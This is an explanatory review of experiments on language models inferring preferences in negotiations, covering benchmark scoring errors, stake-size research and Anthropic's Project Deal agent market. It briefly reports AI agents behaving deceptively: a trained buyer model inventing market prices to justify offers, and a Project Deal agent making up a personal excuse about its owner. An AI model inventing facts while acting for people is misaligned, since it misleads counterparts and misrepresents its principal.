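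Projection was a mistake here because the researchers changed the reader's table at will, so it was not evidence of what anyone else wanted. Someone who knows nothing about a stranger may reasonably treat their own tastes as weak evidence of the stranger's, but only if the two people's preferences are connected in some way. The human negotiators who assumed that the other side ranked the issues as they did made a similar error.

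Other changes mattered less. When the researchers rewrote a negotiator's messages without changing the offers, accuracy was 52.5 per cent with a firmer tone and 47.2 per cent with a more accommodating one. Describing the negotiator as senior or junior did not affect accuracy on the top priority, though the model estimated slightly higher thresholds for senior negotiators.

Projection appeared regardless of which model family wrote the messages or which side it played, and the effect ranged from 13.8 to 17.5 percentage points. But a single model read all the messages, and another might project more or less.

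### More than one person to read

In a two-party negotiation, a reader on one side has only one other table to work out, and every concession the other side makes benefits the reader. A third party makes concessions harder to interpret. If the developer accepts a hiring quota, the residents can't tell whether the developer cares little about the quota or accepted it to win the city's support. Readers in a group can also confuse one player's demands with another's, or project their own priorities onto several people. A resident might assume that everyone cares about the park, or only those who have sided with the residents so far. The experiment by Li and colleagues can't distinguish these possibilities.

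*MIND* (Do, Yoon and Jung, 2026) uses larger groups, with two to four language models planning a trip together. Each model has private ratings, from 1 to 10, for the importance of items such as restaurant prices and accommodation rules. One model proposes an option, and the others estimate the proposer's rating before they vote. The 359 estimates were off by 1.27 points on average, and 90.2 per cent were within 2 points of the true rating. Their correlation with the true ratings was 0.69.

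These results look much better than those from the negotiations above, but the task was easier. The instructions told the speakers to match their tone to their ratings, from strict at 9 or 10 to neutral at 3 or below. They also told the readers that words such as "must" meant 9 or 10, and "prefer" meant 4 or less. The models were largely using a shared code, which a negotiator with something to hide wouldn't do. The ratings were also partly predictable. Do and colleagues formed groups that disagreed on at least three items with ratings between 6 and 8, and a reader who always answered 7 on those items would never be off by more than 1.

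Groups that estimated ratings reached agreement by voting more often than groups that didn't (88.4 against 64.5 per cent with four members). This doesn't show that the estimates caused the difference, because the same groups also received the instructions about tone and were told to yield to anyone who seemed to care more. The experiment also doesn't test whether a reader can keep several tables separate, since each estimate covered only how strongly one proposer felt about one item, which is a single entry in a table.

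### Does a better guess lead to a better deal?

A negotiator who knows the other side's priorities should be able to trade what matters little to itself for something more valuable. Cosentino and colleagues tested this in their car-sale game by giving some players a ranked list of what the other side wanted. They ran 100 negotiations in each condition with the model Qwen3-235B. Scores run from 0, the value of walking away, to 1, the value of the player's ideal contract.

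| Who had the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Negotiations without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informed buyers gained almost nothing, and informed sellers did worse than uninformed ones. The averages appear to leave out failed negotiations. If each failure counts as zero, giving the seller the list lowers the seller's average from about 0.39 to 0.31 and barely changes the buyer's, from 0.57 to 0.56. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, showed much the same pattern when only the seller had the list, with the buyer's score rising by 0.070 and the seller's falling by 0.016.

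The informed players' private reasoning reflected the list they had been given. The researchers used a language model to extract each player's beliefs about the other side from that player's private reasoning. A belief counted as correct if it concerned one of the other side's five most important terms and had the direction right. By the middle of the negotiation, more than 70 per cent of the informed buyers' beliefs were correct. Because the researchers had supplied the answers, this accuracy is weak evidence of an ability to infer preferences from talk. Players without a list were less accurate, though still better than chance.

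The sellers had trouble using what they knew. They tended to move their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted without getting anything valuable in return. For example, when the two sides preferred different models of car or different interiors, sellers who gave way ended up with about the same price as sellers who got their preferred option. Cosentino and colleagues then required both sides to name a term to give up and a term to demand before each offer. Among informed players, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13 to 20 per cent, and the deals were no more efficient.

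The prompts may have contributed to this generosity. They told both sides that "Making a deal is important!" and that any deal above their threshold was better than none. The threshold was the value of the worst possible contract, so almost every contract cleared it. The prompts also advised the informed players to demand something for every concession and to keep as much of the gain as possible. A seller who followed the advice to reach agreement would look like one who didn't know how to bargain.

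Hua and colleagues report more encouraging results from training. They used a small model with 4 billion parameters in four games: Deal or No Deal, CaSiNo, haggling over Craigslist goods, and a job interview with five issues. Before each move, the model had to state what the other side wanted and predict how they would respond. Without training, adding these steps to the prompt lowered the model's average score from 0.454 to 0.353 on a scale from 0 to 1.

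The researchers then trained the model to imitate GPT-5.2. A version trained only on GPT-5.2's moves averaged 0.500, while one also trained on its written inferences and predictions averaged 0.546. Adding the inferences and predictions helped in all four games, but by very different amounts.

| Game | Trained on moves only | Trained on moves, inferences and predictions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
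| Deal or No Deal | 0.580 | 0.596 | 0.016 |
| CaSiNo | 0.492 | 0.512 | 0.020 |
| Job interview | 0.482 | 0.522 | 0.040 |
| Craigslist | 0.445 | 0.552 | 0.107 |

More than half of the total improvement came from Craigslist, where the players bargain over a single price and there are no priorities to infer. In the three games with priorities to infer, the average improvement was about 0.025. Repeated tests of the same model elsewhere in the paper often differ by 0.01 or 0.02, so the gains in Deal or No Deal and CaSiNo may be noise.

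The training also improved predictions of the other side's next move much more than identification of its preferences. The untrained model identified preferences correctly 62 per cent of the time, and training raised this to between 63 and 71 per cent, depending on the game. It predicted the next move correctly about 54 per cent of the time, and training raised this by roughly 30 percentage points. Trained versions that predicted moves better also scored better, while accuracy about preferences had little connection with the score. This is only a correlation, and Hua and colleagues did not test whether training on any other useful written reasoning would also have improved the scores.

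The paper's main training programme, SocialRL, is a rival method that rewards a model for the deal it gets and doesn't ask it to state what the other side wants. Separate models trained this way for the same four games averaged about 0.58. Models therefore didn't need to state the other side's preferences to bargain better, though they may have learned to infer them without writing them down.

The car-sale experiment is the stronger evidence on whether knowing the other side's priorities helps, because the researchers changed exactly that and repeated the test with another model. It is also consistent with the training results. A seller who knows which car the buyer wants still needs to predict how much more the buyer would pay for it, and a ranked list doesn't provide that. But neither Qwen3-235B nor DeepSeek-R1 had received Hua and colleagues' training, and a model that had learned to bargain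 might benefit from the list. Giving the list to the trained models would be a simple way to test this.

Better information did help the two sides jointly. In the car sale, their combined score rose from 1.096 when neither had a list to 1.148 when both did, and the deals moved closer to the efficient ones. Li and colleagues found weaker evidence of this. Each of their negotiations included an issue on which both sides wanted the same outcome. Pairs with above-average accuracy secured that outcome 26.7 per cent of the time, compared with 18.8 per cent for the other pairs, although both groups lost nearly the same total value. The six-party game of Konishi and colleagues rewards this use of inference because the leader has to find a deal that the others can accept. That may be why rough estimates were useful there, while accurate information did little for the car sellers.

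Training can also make a negotiator's target harder to infer. In the Craigslist game, the buyer mentioned its private target price in 52.7 per cent of its messages before imitation training, so a reader could often take the number directly from the conversation. After training, it did so in only 1 per cent. The trained buyer also opened far below its target and sometimes invented market prices to justify its offers. Methods that work on transcripts from untrained models may therefore do much worse on negotiators trained this way, especially if the methods assume that negotiators are sincere.

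## What besides the conversation affects a benchmark's scores?

If a language model correctly names most of the other players' preferences, it may have learnt them from the negotiation or guessed them from the players' names. Agreement rates also depend on the scoring program, the scenario and the prompt, as well as on the negotiation. An exact payoff table removes none of these influences. The six-party game is well suited to studying them because its designers published the score sheets, prompts and code, and two groups at the University of Amsterdam tried to reproduce the results.

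### Guessing before anyone speaks

Before the negotiation began, Abdelnabi and colleagues asked each player to guess which option every other player preferred on each issue. GPT-4's guesses matched the score sheets 61 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5's 42 per cent. Random guesses would have been right about a quarter of the time.

The instructions made many of the answers easy. Every player read that the neighbouring cities were asking for compensation and that the Green Alliance feared for the seals and whales. Eventix also read that the Green Alliance would give its highest score to improving the environment, so part of the 61 per cent required no inference. GPT-4 did work out some things that were not in the prompts, such as that the Green Alliance might not care who got the jobs.

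A reader's accuracy after a conversation means little without the same reader's accuracy before it. Suppose one reader improves from 61 to 75 per cent and another from 42 to 65. The first has the higher final score, but the second gained 23 points from the conversation, compared with 14 for the first. The second also closed slightly more of the gap to a perfect score, 40 per cent compared with 36. Both measurements should use the same instructions and the same score sheet, because readers sometimes project their own priorities onto others.

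Few studies report this baseline, which is how far off a model's estimates are when it has read only the role descriptions. Konishi and colleagues compared their estimates with the true scores only after the negotiation, so readers can't tell how much their language model learnt about the environmental group from the 24 rounds of talk.

In some games, the players' roles reveal nothing about their priorities. Both players in CaSiNo are campers, and *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) explains that each camper can rank food, water and firewood in only six orders. If all six are equally common, a reader who hasn't seen the conversation will name the right order one time in six.

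A designer could bring the six-party game closer to this by dealing the score sheets to the roles at random. The Green Alliance might then care most about union jobs and not at all about whales. That would test more cleanly what a reader learns from the conversation, but the scenario would be stranger because common sense would mislead the reader. In real negotiations, it is useful to know what environmental groups usually want. A compromise is to write several plausible sheets for each role and draw one for each game. One Green Alliance might care mainly about wildlife, another about keeping buildings off the sea, and a third about limiting public spending on the project. A reader could still use common sense to narrow the possibilities, but would need the conversation to work out which sheet had been drawn.

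### Finding a deal without negotiating

A model that can guess what the other players want may be able to find an acceptable deal without talking to them. García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, tested this by giving the lead company its usual instructions but nobody to talk to. In ten games with all six players, GPT-4o mini found a feasible deal 80 per cent of the time. Alone, it succeeded 80 per cent of the time when it could revise its proposal over six rounds, and 90 per cent when it had only one round. Qwen 2.5 32B succeeded in 60 per cent of the full games, and alone it proposed the same feasible deal every time.

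García and colleagues conclude that the benchmark does not measure communication or negotiation, but their own results are more mixed. With a different prompt, GPT-4o mini succeeded in 70 per cent of full games and 30 per cent when the lead player worked alone. In a version with greedy players, Qwen succeeded in 30 per cent of full games and never when the lead player worked alone. In the ordinary game, three in ten of Qwen's conversations produced a unanimous deal, but its solo proposal never satisfied all six players. Talking evidently helped in some conditions, but a high success rate is not enough to show that it did, so a benchmark should also report how the lead player does alone.

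### Four ways to count the same deals

The scoring program can also depart from the game's rules. The other reproduction, by Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, found several such errors in the original code.

The most serious problem concerns the 10-point bonus that Eventix, the lead company, earns for a unanimous deal. Instead of adding the bonus, the scoring program lowered Eventix's threshold from 55 to 45, whether or not the others accepted. Suppose Eventix proposes a grant of £1 billion, an onshore location, precautions to protect wildlife, £100 million in compensation, and equal numbers of union and non-union jobs. Eventix scores 52. The union scores 43, which is below its threshold of 50, so Eventix gets no bonus and should refuse its own deal because 52 is below 55. The program counts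 the deal as a success because 52 is above the lowered threshold and only the union objects.

A second discrepancy is that the program accepted scores exactly equal to a threshold, which the paper's definition excludes. Scoring all 720 deals on the published sheets shows how much these details matter.

| Scoring rule | Feasible deals | Deals that suit all six |
|---|---|---|
| Players must exceed their thresholds | 43 | 9 |
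| Reaching the threshold is enough | 55 | 12 |
| The same, plus 10 points for Eventix if the other five accept | 77 | 34 |
| The same as the second row, but with Eventix's threshold always 10 points lower | 108 | 34 |

The second row gives the numbers in the original paper. The third gives the 77 feasible deals that García and colleagues report as their correction, so they probably counted the bonus. This row also best fits what the players were told. The fourth row has almost twice the original paper's number of feasible deals, which makes success easier. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues removed the lowered threshold but did not add the bonus for unanimous deals. Their version may be slightly too strict, because it rejects 22 deals that would clear Eventix's threshold with the bonus.

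Other errors arose when the program read the models' answers. If it could not find a deal in the lead's final answer, it scored the lead's last readable proposal instead. This raised success rates, especially for models that often broke the formatting rules. García and colleagues describe an error that could lower scores. The program ignored the tags it had asked models to put their deals in and searched the whole public answer for option codes. A model that described an option in words, such as the amount of a loan, could lose credit for a good deal.

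Formatting errors also inflated the benchmark's measure of how often weak models leaked their secret scores. Each model wrote its private reasoning and its public message in a single response, separated by tags. If a model left out a tag, the program could show its private reasoning to everyone. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found that most of the leaks in their runs happened this way. When they fixed the problem, the measured leakage for the small model Llama-3-8B fell from 69 per cent to zero.

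Seeing private reasoning could also make agreement easier, and Carrasco Pollo and colleagues say this is why success rates fell after the fix. Their figures only partly support this. Success fell for four of the six models that had leaked, including a drop from 65 to 44 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, but rose for the other two. The new rates also exclude games the program abandoned because it could not read an answer, which makes the comparison less reliable.

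Carrasco Pollo and colleagues do not think the errors invalidate the original paper. That seems fair for the formatting errors, because most of the paper's conclusions rest on GPT-4, which followed the format. The lowered threshold is more worrying because it could make any model's failures count as successes. Its effect on GPT-4's published success rate depends on how many final deals gave the lead company between 45 and 54 points, and finding that number would require checking the original logs.

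### Models that change places

Even with correct scoring, one game may not show which model negotiates best. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues ran three models 20 times on each of the benchmark's five games. They also tested a simple rule, with no language model, in which players take turns changing the latest deal. Each player goes through the issues in random order and switches each to the option worth most to that player, stopping once the deal meets the player's threshold. The table shows how often the final deal was feasible. GPT-4's figures come from the original paper.

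| Game | Simple rule | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63% | 81% | 55% | 80% | 85% |
| Original, reworded | – | 86% | 55% | 60% | 95% |
| New game 1 | 79% | 65% | 35% | 25% | 80% |
| New game 2 | 68% | 70% | 15% | 40% | 30% |
| New game 3 | 83% | 86% | 55% | 0% | 80% |

Many of these differences could be chance. A model that succeeds half the time in the long run will score between 30 and 70 per cent in about 95 per cent of 20-game sets. Qwen's 10-point deficit to Mistral-Small in the second new game is therefore little evidence of a real difference. But chance can't plausibly explain why Mistral-Small beat GPT-4o mini by 25 points in the original game and lost to it by 55 in the third new one. A researcher who had tested the models on only one of those games would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which did better in the other.

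The simple rule beat GPT-4o mini in every game where they can be compared. It also reached unanimous agreement more often than any of the four models in all four games, though it led GPT-4 by only one point in the last. Players following the rule learn something from one another, because each receives a deal that the previous player has adjusted, and they never add up their points wrongly. Still, a model that does worse than this rule has shown little evidence of negotiating skill. The original paper reported much lower success for its version of the rule, in which players started with their most important issues. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues could not reproduce those figures, because the code was unavailable and the paper did not define importance clearly.

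Stronger models did beat the rule in the original game. Two models trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 found feasible deals in 90 and 95 per cent of games, so it was already almost too easy for models released in early 2025.

The prompt can affect scores as much as the game does. Abdelnabi and colleagues tried six prompts on GPT-4, which succeeded in 15 to 81 per cent of games depending on the prompt. They used GPT-4's best prompt for all the other models, which may have favoured GPT-4. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tried all 16 combinations of four prompt components, such as asking the model to consider what the others want or to plan its next turn. Qwen2.5-72B scored between 80 and 95 per cent, while GPT-4o mini scored between 5 and 65 per cent and did best with none of the components. Qwen scored higher with every prompt, by 20 to 85 percentage points.

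### The same story again

New games test a model's general ability only if they differ in ways that matter. All five published games are about construction projects. Abdelnabi and colleagues published the prompt they used to generate new scenarios, and when Carrasco Pollo and colleagues gave it to GPT-4 ten times, all ten scenarios were about construction projects too. The prompt specifies that one player "is proposing a project" and that the issues involve the project's resources. Without those words, GPT-4 wrote scenarios on other subjects, including a military budget and planning a conference.

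The games' lack of variety makes it easier to guess players' preferences from the story. A model that knows what environmentalists, unions and developers usually want has an advantage in most construction disputes, so success in several of them is weaker evidence of general skill than it appears. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also compared the games' score sheets. The share of options worth zero points ranged from 24 to 43 per cent, and the average overlap between players' scores ranged from 19 to 30 per cent. The researchers call these differences fairly small but accept that such narrow ranges don't prove a lack of diversity.

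A model's training data may also include the games. The researchers wrote their own descriptions for the original game, but kept much the same parties and issues as Harborco, the 1985 teaching case. More importantly, they have since published their full score sheets, so a newer model's training data could include the payoffs used for scoring.

We don't know whether models' prior exposure to the payoff tables has affected any results, because neither reproduction tested for it. Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (2024) that negotiation games avoid accidental leaks of test data. That is true of the conversation, which is new each time, but a model could still memorise a fixed payoff table. GPT-4 did about as well when Abdelnabi and colleagues changed the names in the game (86 per cent, against 81 with the original names), which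 suggests that it did not depend on the exact wording. But the reworded game has the same payoffs, so GPT-4 may still have been familiar with the underlying case. A more direct test would be to ask a model for the score sheets before the game, then change the numbers in ways that still suit the roles and ask again. If its guesses matched the published numbers much better than the new ones, it had probably seen the published sheets.

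Abdelnabi and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They warned that models outgrow benchmarks and that test material ends up in training data, and they designed their game so that others could make it harder or replace it. The reproduction confirmed that the difficulty is adjustable, since lower thresholds and fewer players made agreement easier. But raising the thresholds doesn't change the roles or the points for each option, so a model that could already guess or remember those points would still be able to.

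### What designers can change

The simplest improvement is to draw new payoff tables for each round of testing, from several plausible ones for each role, and to include scenarios other than construction. Designers can publish the tables after testing ends. Keeping them secret permanently would protect the answers but prevent outsiders from finding mistakes like the one with the bonus.

They can also test the scoring program on a few deals they have scored by hand. For the six-party game, these should include a deal that gives a player exactly its threshold, one that passes only because of the bonus, one that narrowly misses the bonus, and a final answer with no deal. To prevent accidental leaks, they can request the private reasoning and the public message separately, as García and colleagues suggest. García and colleagues also recommend letting players vote on deals instead of accepting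 deals on their behalf. Sarker and colleagues let players vote in their repeated game, although they still told each player what the others were likely to care about.

Comparisons between models need several games, several prompts and many more than 20 runs. Konishi and colleagues ran 500 games for each method, enough for a method with a true success rate of 50 per cent to score between about 46 and 54 per cent in 19 out of 20 experiments. But their version of the game has fewer feasible deals, so their success rates are not directly comparable with those from the original. Clembench, a benchmark of dialogue games described in *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (2025), avoids such mix-ups by giving each set of games a version number. It also runs every model with the same settings and publishes the records.

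When runs are expensive, designers can learn more from each one by pairing them, so that both conditions start from the same game and differ only in the feature under study. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) bases its statistics on paired games and publishes its prompts, the models' actions and the result of every game. Another researcher can use these records to correct a scoring error by recounting the deals, without running the models again.

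## Do the findings hold when the stakes are real?

The players in most of the studies described so far had little to win or lose. A student who plays the residents in the building-site game may have a few dollars at stake, while a real resident may have much of the value of a house. The resident may also have used the existing park for years, whereas the student read ten minutes ago that a large park is worth 60 points. Unlike the student, the resident will go on meeting the people on the other side after the negotiation ends. Studying one of these differences provides little evidence about the others.

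### Larger sums

Most studies of larger rewards use the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the second must accept, or the ultimatum game, in which the second player can refuse the split and leave both with nothing.

*Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combined 31 comparisons between smaller and larger sums of real money, covering 3,233 people. In the dictator game, where the other player can't refuse, the share offered fell by 0.14 standard deviations as the sum grew, which is a small effect. In the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse, it fell by 0.02 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.10 to 0.14), which is no measurable difference. But the median top stake in the ultimatum studies was only $100, and the analysis doesn't cover how the other player responded.

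Refusals at high stakes are hard to study because few people make offers low enough to provoke one. To elicit low offers, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes matter in ultimatum games*, explained to proposers why a very low offer could make sense. They ran the experiment in eight Indian villages, where a research budget could cover stakes that were very large by local standards. Each of the 458 participants played once, and 88 per cent of the offers were below 30 per cent of the sum. *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games* (Karagözoğlu and Urhan, 2016) gives the refusal rates for one version of the experiment.

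| Sum to divide | Hours of local pay | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| 20 rupees | 1.6 | 46% |
| 200 rupees | 16 | 36% |
| 2,000 rupees | 160 | 20% |
| 20,000 rupees | 1,600 | 0% |

*On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a short outline of the experiment, reports one refusal in 24 games at the highest stake.

Refusing a fifth of 20 rupees means giving up about 20 minutes' pay, and many people will do that to punish a stingy proposer. A fifth of 20,000 rupees is 320 hours' pay. But if people would give up only a fixed amount to punish an unfair offer, refusals should have disappeared well before the sum reached 2,000 rupees, where a fifth is still worth 32 hours' pay. The amount people will give up seems to rise with the stakes, but more slowly than the stakes do.

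Larger sums may also matter only once people have practised. Bob Slonim and Alvin Roth ran the ultimatum game in Slovakia in 1998, with stakes worth 2.5, 12.5 and 62.5 hours' wages and ten rounds against different partners. Inexperienced players behaved much the same at every stake. But over all ten rounds, responders refused 17.1 per cent of offers at the lowest stake, 12.1 per cent at the middle and 8.8 per cent at the highest, and proposers playing for the highest stake slowly learnt to offer less. These differences could go undetected in an experiment where everyone negotiates only once.

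These results suggest that experiments with small payments exaggerate how often players depart from the payoff table by rejecting the deal that pays them more. Residents who dislike falling behind the city may turn down a deal worth 70 points in favour of one worth 60. This costs them 10 cents at a cent a point but $1,000 at $100 a point, and fewer people would do it at the higher rate. Generous proposals remain hard to interpret when the stakes are high, because a developer who fears a refusal also has more to lose from it.

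Both games involve only two people and a single sum. The highest-stakes group negotiations in the survey by Karagözoğlu and Urhan took place at the end of online poker tournaments, which Goldreich and Pomorski studied in 2011. Once nine or fewer players remain, any of them can propose sharing out the prize money instead of playing on. In 1,246 tournaments with an average prize pool of about $80,000, somebody made a proposal 65 per cent of the time, and the players reached an agreement 31 per cent of the time. The size of the prize pool made very little difference to either figure, but players choose which tournaments to enter, so those competing for large prizes may differ from the rest in ways that hide an effect of the money. The players have something like a partly public payoff table. Everyone can see each rival's chips, which give a rough idea of what that rival could win by playing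 on, but not how skilful or cautious the rival is.

### Imaginary money

Many negotiation exercises don't pay participants, and the evidence on whether this matters is mixed. In a 1994 experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, dictators gave away much more when the money was imaginary. But when Christoph Engel combined more than a hundred dictator experiments in 2011, he found similar behaviour with real and imaginary money. In an ultimatum game that Lisa Cameron ran in Indonesia in 1999, proposers offered about the same either way, but the other players were less willing to accept low offers when the money was imaginary. Players lose nothing by refusing imaginary money, so negotiators who play only for points may hold out for fairness more often than they would if paid.

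Real stakes can change how individuals behave without changing the average. Avner Ben-Ner and colleagues found in 2008 that people gave about as much real money as imaginary money on average, but agreeable people gave more when the money was real and extraverts gave more when it was imaginary. This matters little for measuring how often groups reach agreement. It matters more when a researcher treats each player's table as the ground truth about what that player wants, because the table may fit some personalities better when it pays real money and others better when it doesn't.

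### Tokens and mugs

Players get their preferences from a sheet of paper, however much each point is worth. *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1990) compared assigned preferences like these with ones people already had. In the first experiment, 44 Cornell University students traded tokens in three markets. The experimenters had privately told each student how much cash a token would bring them, so the values were induced. The experimenters then gave every second student a coffee mug, which cost $6 in the university shop, and opened a market in mugs under the same rules.

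About half the mugs should have changed hands, because chance would leave about 11 of the 22 students who liked the mugs most without one, and each of them should have been able to buy from an owner who liked mugs less. The students made 33 token trades over the three markets, exactly as many as the assigned values predicted. They made 20 per cent of the predicted trades in mugs, and 41 per cent in a later market for boxed pens. The median owner wanted more than twice what the median buyer would pay. Over four experiments of this kind, trade reached 91 per cent of the predicted volume for tokens and 31 per cent for goods, and repeating the markets did not close the gap.

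The tokens served as a control. If the rules had confused the students, or if trading had been too much trouble, they would have traded too few tokens as well. The token markets also worked in a later experiment with imaginary payoffs, where participants made 29 of the 31 predicted trades. People can evidently follow a single assigned number without being paid, although following a sheet that covers several issues is much harder.

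Another experiment helps to explain the missing trades. Kahneman and colleagues asked some students for the lowest price they would accept for a mug they owned, and others for the highest price they would pay for one. A third group chose between receiving a mug and receiving money. The median values were $7.12 for sellers, $2.87 for buyers and $3.12 for choosers. Sellers and choosers faced the same decision, since both would go home with either a mug or cash. But sellers already thought of the mug as theirs, so their reluctance to part with it was the main obstacle to trade.

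### What a score sheet for a home would have to include

A score sheet normally gives an option the same value whether the player already has it or hopes to get it. In the building-site game, the residents get 30 points for a low tower and 60 for a large park, so accepting a high tower in return for a large park leaves them 30 points better off. Now suppose that they have lived with an open skyline for years, and that losing it hurts twice as much as gaining it would please them. The loss then counts as 60 points, which cancels the gain from the park. If they refused the trade, a researcher relying on the score sheet would wrongly call it a mistake.

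The same applies to jobs. A candidate who hopes to work from home on Fridays and an employee who stands to lose that arrangement are negotiating over the same option, but the employee may demand far more to give it up than the candidate would concede to get it. A designer could give them different payoff sheets, but would need to know how large the difference is, and an experiment with mugs can't supply a figure for careers or houses. The values might even change during the talks if a player began to treat the other side's provisional concession as something they already had.

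Some real negotiators resemble the token traders more closely. Kahneman and colleagues did not expect an endowment effect for goods held only for resale, because a dealer values stock for the money it will bring. A payoff table therefore models a wholesaler buying paper, or a lawyer following a client's written instructions, more faithfully than it models a family selling the house where its children grew up.

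### Does the laboratory change behaviour?

Someone could have the right preferences and the right sum at stake, and still act differently because an experimenter is watching. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, name five influences on laboratory behaviour besides the calculation of monetary gain: moral concerns, scrutiny by others, the context of the decision, the kind of people who take part, and the size of the stakes. They express the satisfaction that a person gets from an action *a* as

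*U* = *M*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) + *W*(*a*, *v*).

*W* is the effect on the person's wealth and *M* is the moral cost or benefit. The amount of money at stake is *v*, the strength of the social norm against the action is *n*, and the degree of scrutiny is *s*.

Suppose a student playing the developer could gain 20 points by falsely claiming that a hiring quota would bankrupt the project. At 10 cents a point, the lie earns $2. The student will tell the truth if lying in front of an experimenter feels as bad as losing $5, but will lie if nobody is watching and the discomfort falls to $1. At $1 a point, the lie would earn $20, which outweighs either amount of discomfort. But taking $20 from someone by lying may also feel worse than taking $2. Levitt and List expect the gain to outweigh the discomfort as the stakes rise, though not in every case.

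They argue that close observation in the laboratory makes people look more considerate than they are elsewhere. Experiments List published in 2006 support this. Sports-card dealers who knew they were in an experiment gave buyers better quality in return for higher offers, but dealers at a real market, who did not know they were being studied, did this much less. When a choice has no moral side, only wealth counts in the formula, so scrutiny makes no difference.

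Colin Camerer replied in 2011 that most experiments test general principles, so a laboratory need not resemble any particular real setting. He also argued that when researchers had deliberately matched the laboratory to the field, the results usually agreed, and that nobody had replicated a clear failure to agree. Al-Ubaydli and List answered in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics* that strong conclusions have to wait for more field experiments that bridge the two settings.

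The two sides disagree partly because they have different experiments in mind. A typical student game can be a poor guide to a market even if one carefully matched to it would be good. Few score-sheet negotiations are matched to a particular dispute, so Camerer's argument gives them only limited support.

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, tested whether people's choices in typical games match their behaviour elsewhere. Participants came to a laboratory on three days in one week. On the first day, they reported how often they had done things such as giving to charity or helping a stranger with bags. On the second, they played seven games, including dictator and ultimatum games, mostly with £10 to divide or invest. On the third, they did an unrelated task and, as they left, encountered a staged situation in which they could give money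 or help somebody. Their choices in the games did not significantly explain their behaviour in these situations or their reports about the past. Of the 26 earlier comparisons that the paper sorts by result, 7 found a connection, 5 found none and 14 had mixed results. These counts may overstate the evidence for a connection, because researchers are more likely to publish a connection than the lack of one.

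These games measure how much people care about others, which a payoff table leaves out, so the results don't show that people would disregard their own payoffs outside the laboratory. They do show that researchers shouldn't assume an estimate of how much a negotiator values other people's points in one setting will hold in another. The estimate may be too high or too low. Someone selling a car in private faces less scrutiny than a student in a laboratory, but a union leader whose members are following the talks faces more.

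### Agents with other people's belongings to sell

When a language model negotiates on a person's behalf, that person bears the consequences and has their own wishes, not ones assigned by an experimenter. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, tried this with 69 of its employees in December 2025 (*Project Deal*, 2026). Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The company turned the answers into a prompt for each employee's agent and gave each employee a budget of $100. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals over the company's messaging system without consulting the employees.

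The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Afterwards the employees met and handed over the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

Anthropic ran the same market four times in parallel, and only one run led to real exchanges. In that run and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the remaining two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Participants did not know about this difference until they had completed a survey.

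| Measure | Opus 4.5 compared with Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | about 2 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Average fairness rating, where 4 is fair to both sides | 4.05 against 4.06 |
| Which run's results people ranked higher | Opus 17, Haiku 11 |

The price differences are large relative to the median sale price of $12. In one case, the same broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when an Opus agent represented the seller and $38 when a Haiku agent did. People's bargaining instructions seemed to matter much less. Agents with aggressive instructions were not significantly more likely to sell, and did not get significantly better prices after controlling for what their owners had asked for. Anthropic notes some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's characteristics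 and prompting strategies affected their agents' performance.

The survey is too small to establish Anthropic's conclusion that people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 61 per cent ranked the Opus result higher. If that were the true rate among all such people, a survey of 28 would find a statistically significant preference only about one time in six. The average fairness rating could also hide unfair deals, because the scale ran from unfair to one side to unfair to the other, and deals that favoured buyers could cancel out deals that favoured sellers.

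Participants may also have had little to notice, since the average person in the real run sold between two and three things and bought as many, and price gaps of the size in the table would have come to about $14 a person. They saw their results from all four runs before ranking them, which is more than a customer would normally see. Someone who sold a bike for $38 usually couldn't know that another agent could have got $65.

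### What a price doesn't reveal

Without payoff tables, Anthropic could compare prices and count deals but could not calculate how much anyone gained. If a bike is worth *s* to the seller and *b* to the buyer, and they agree on a price *p*, the seller gains *p* − *s* and the buyer gains *b* − *p*. Together they gain

(*p* − *s*) + (*b* − *p*) = *b* − *s*.

The price determines how the buyer and seller divide the gain from a trade, but the size of the gain depends on how much each of them values the item, which nobody recorded. Without those values, nobody can say how many good trades the agents missed, or whether the two extra deals that Opus made for each person were all worth making. An agent could, for example, complete a deal by selling a guitar for less than it was worth to its owner.

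An agent can read a person's tastes correctly and still buy the wrong thing. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. A second snowboard is usually worth much less than the first, and the interview had evidently not covered that.

The transcripts are an unreliable substitute for the missing values because an agent can invent facts about its owner. One agent, while arranging for a colleague to spend a day with someone's dog, explained a delay by saying that it had been busy moving into a new place. A reader who believed such remarks could form beliefs about the owner that were unfounded in anything the owner had said.

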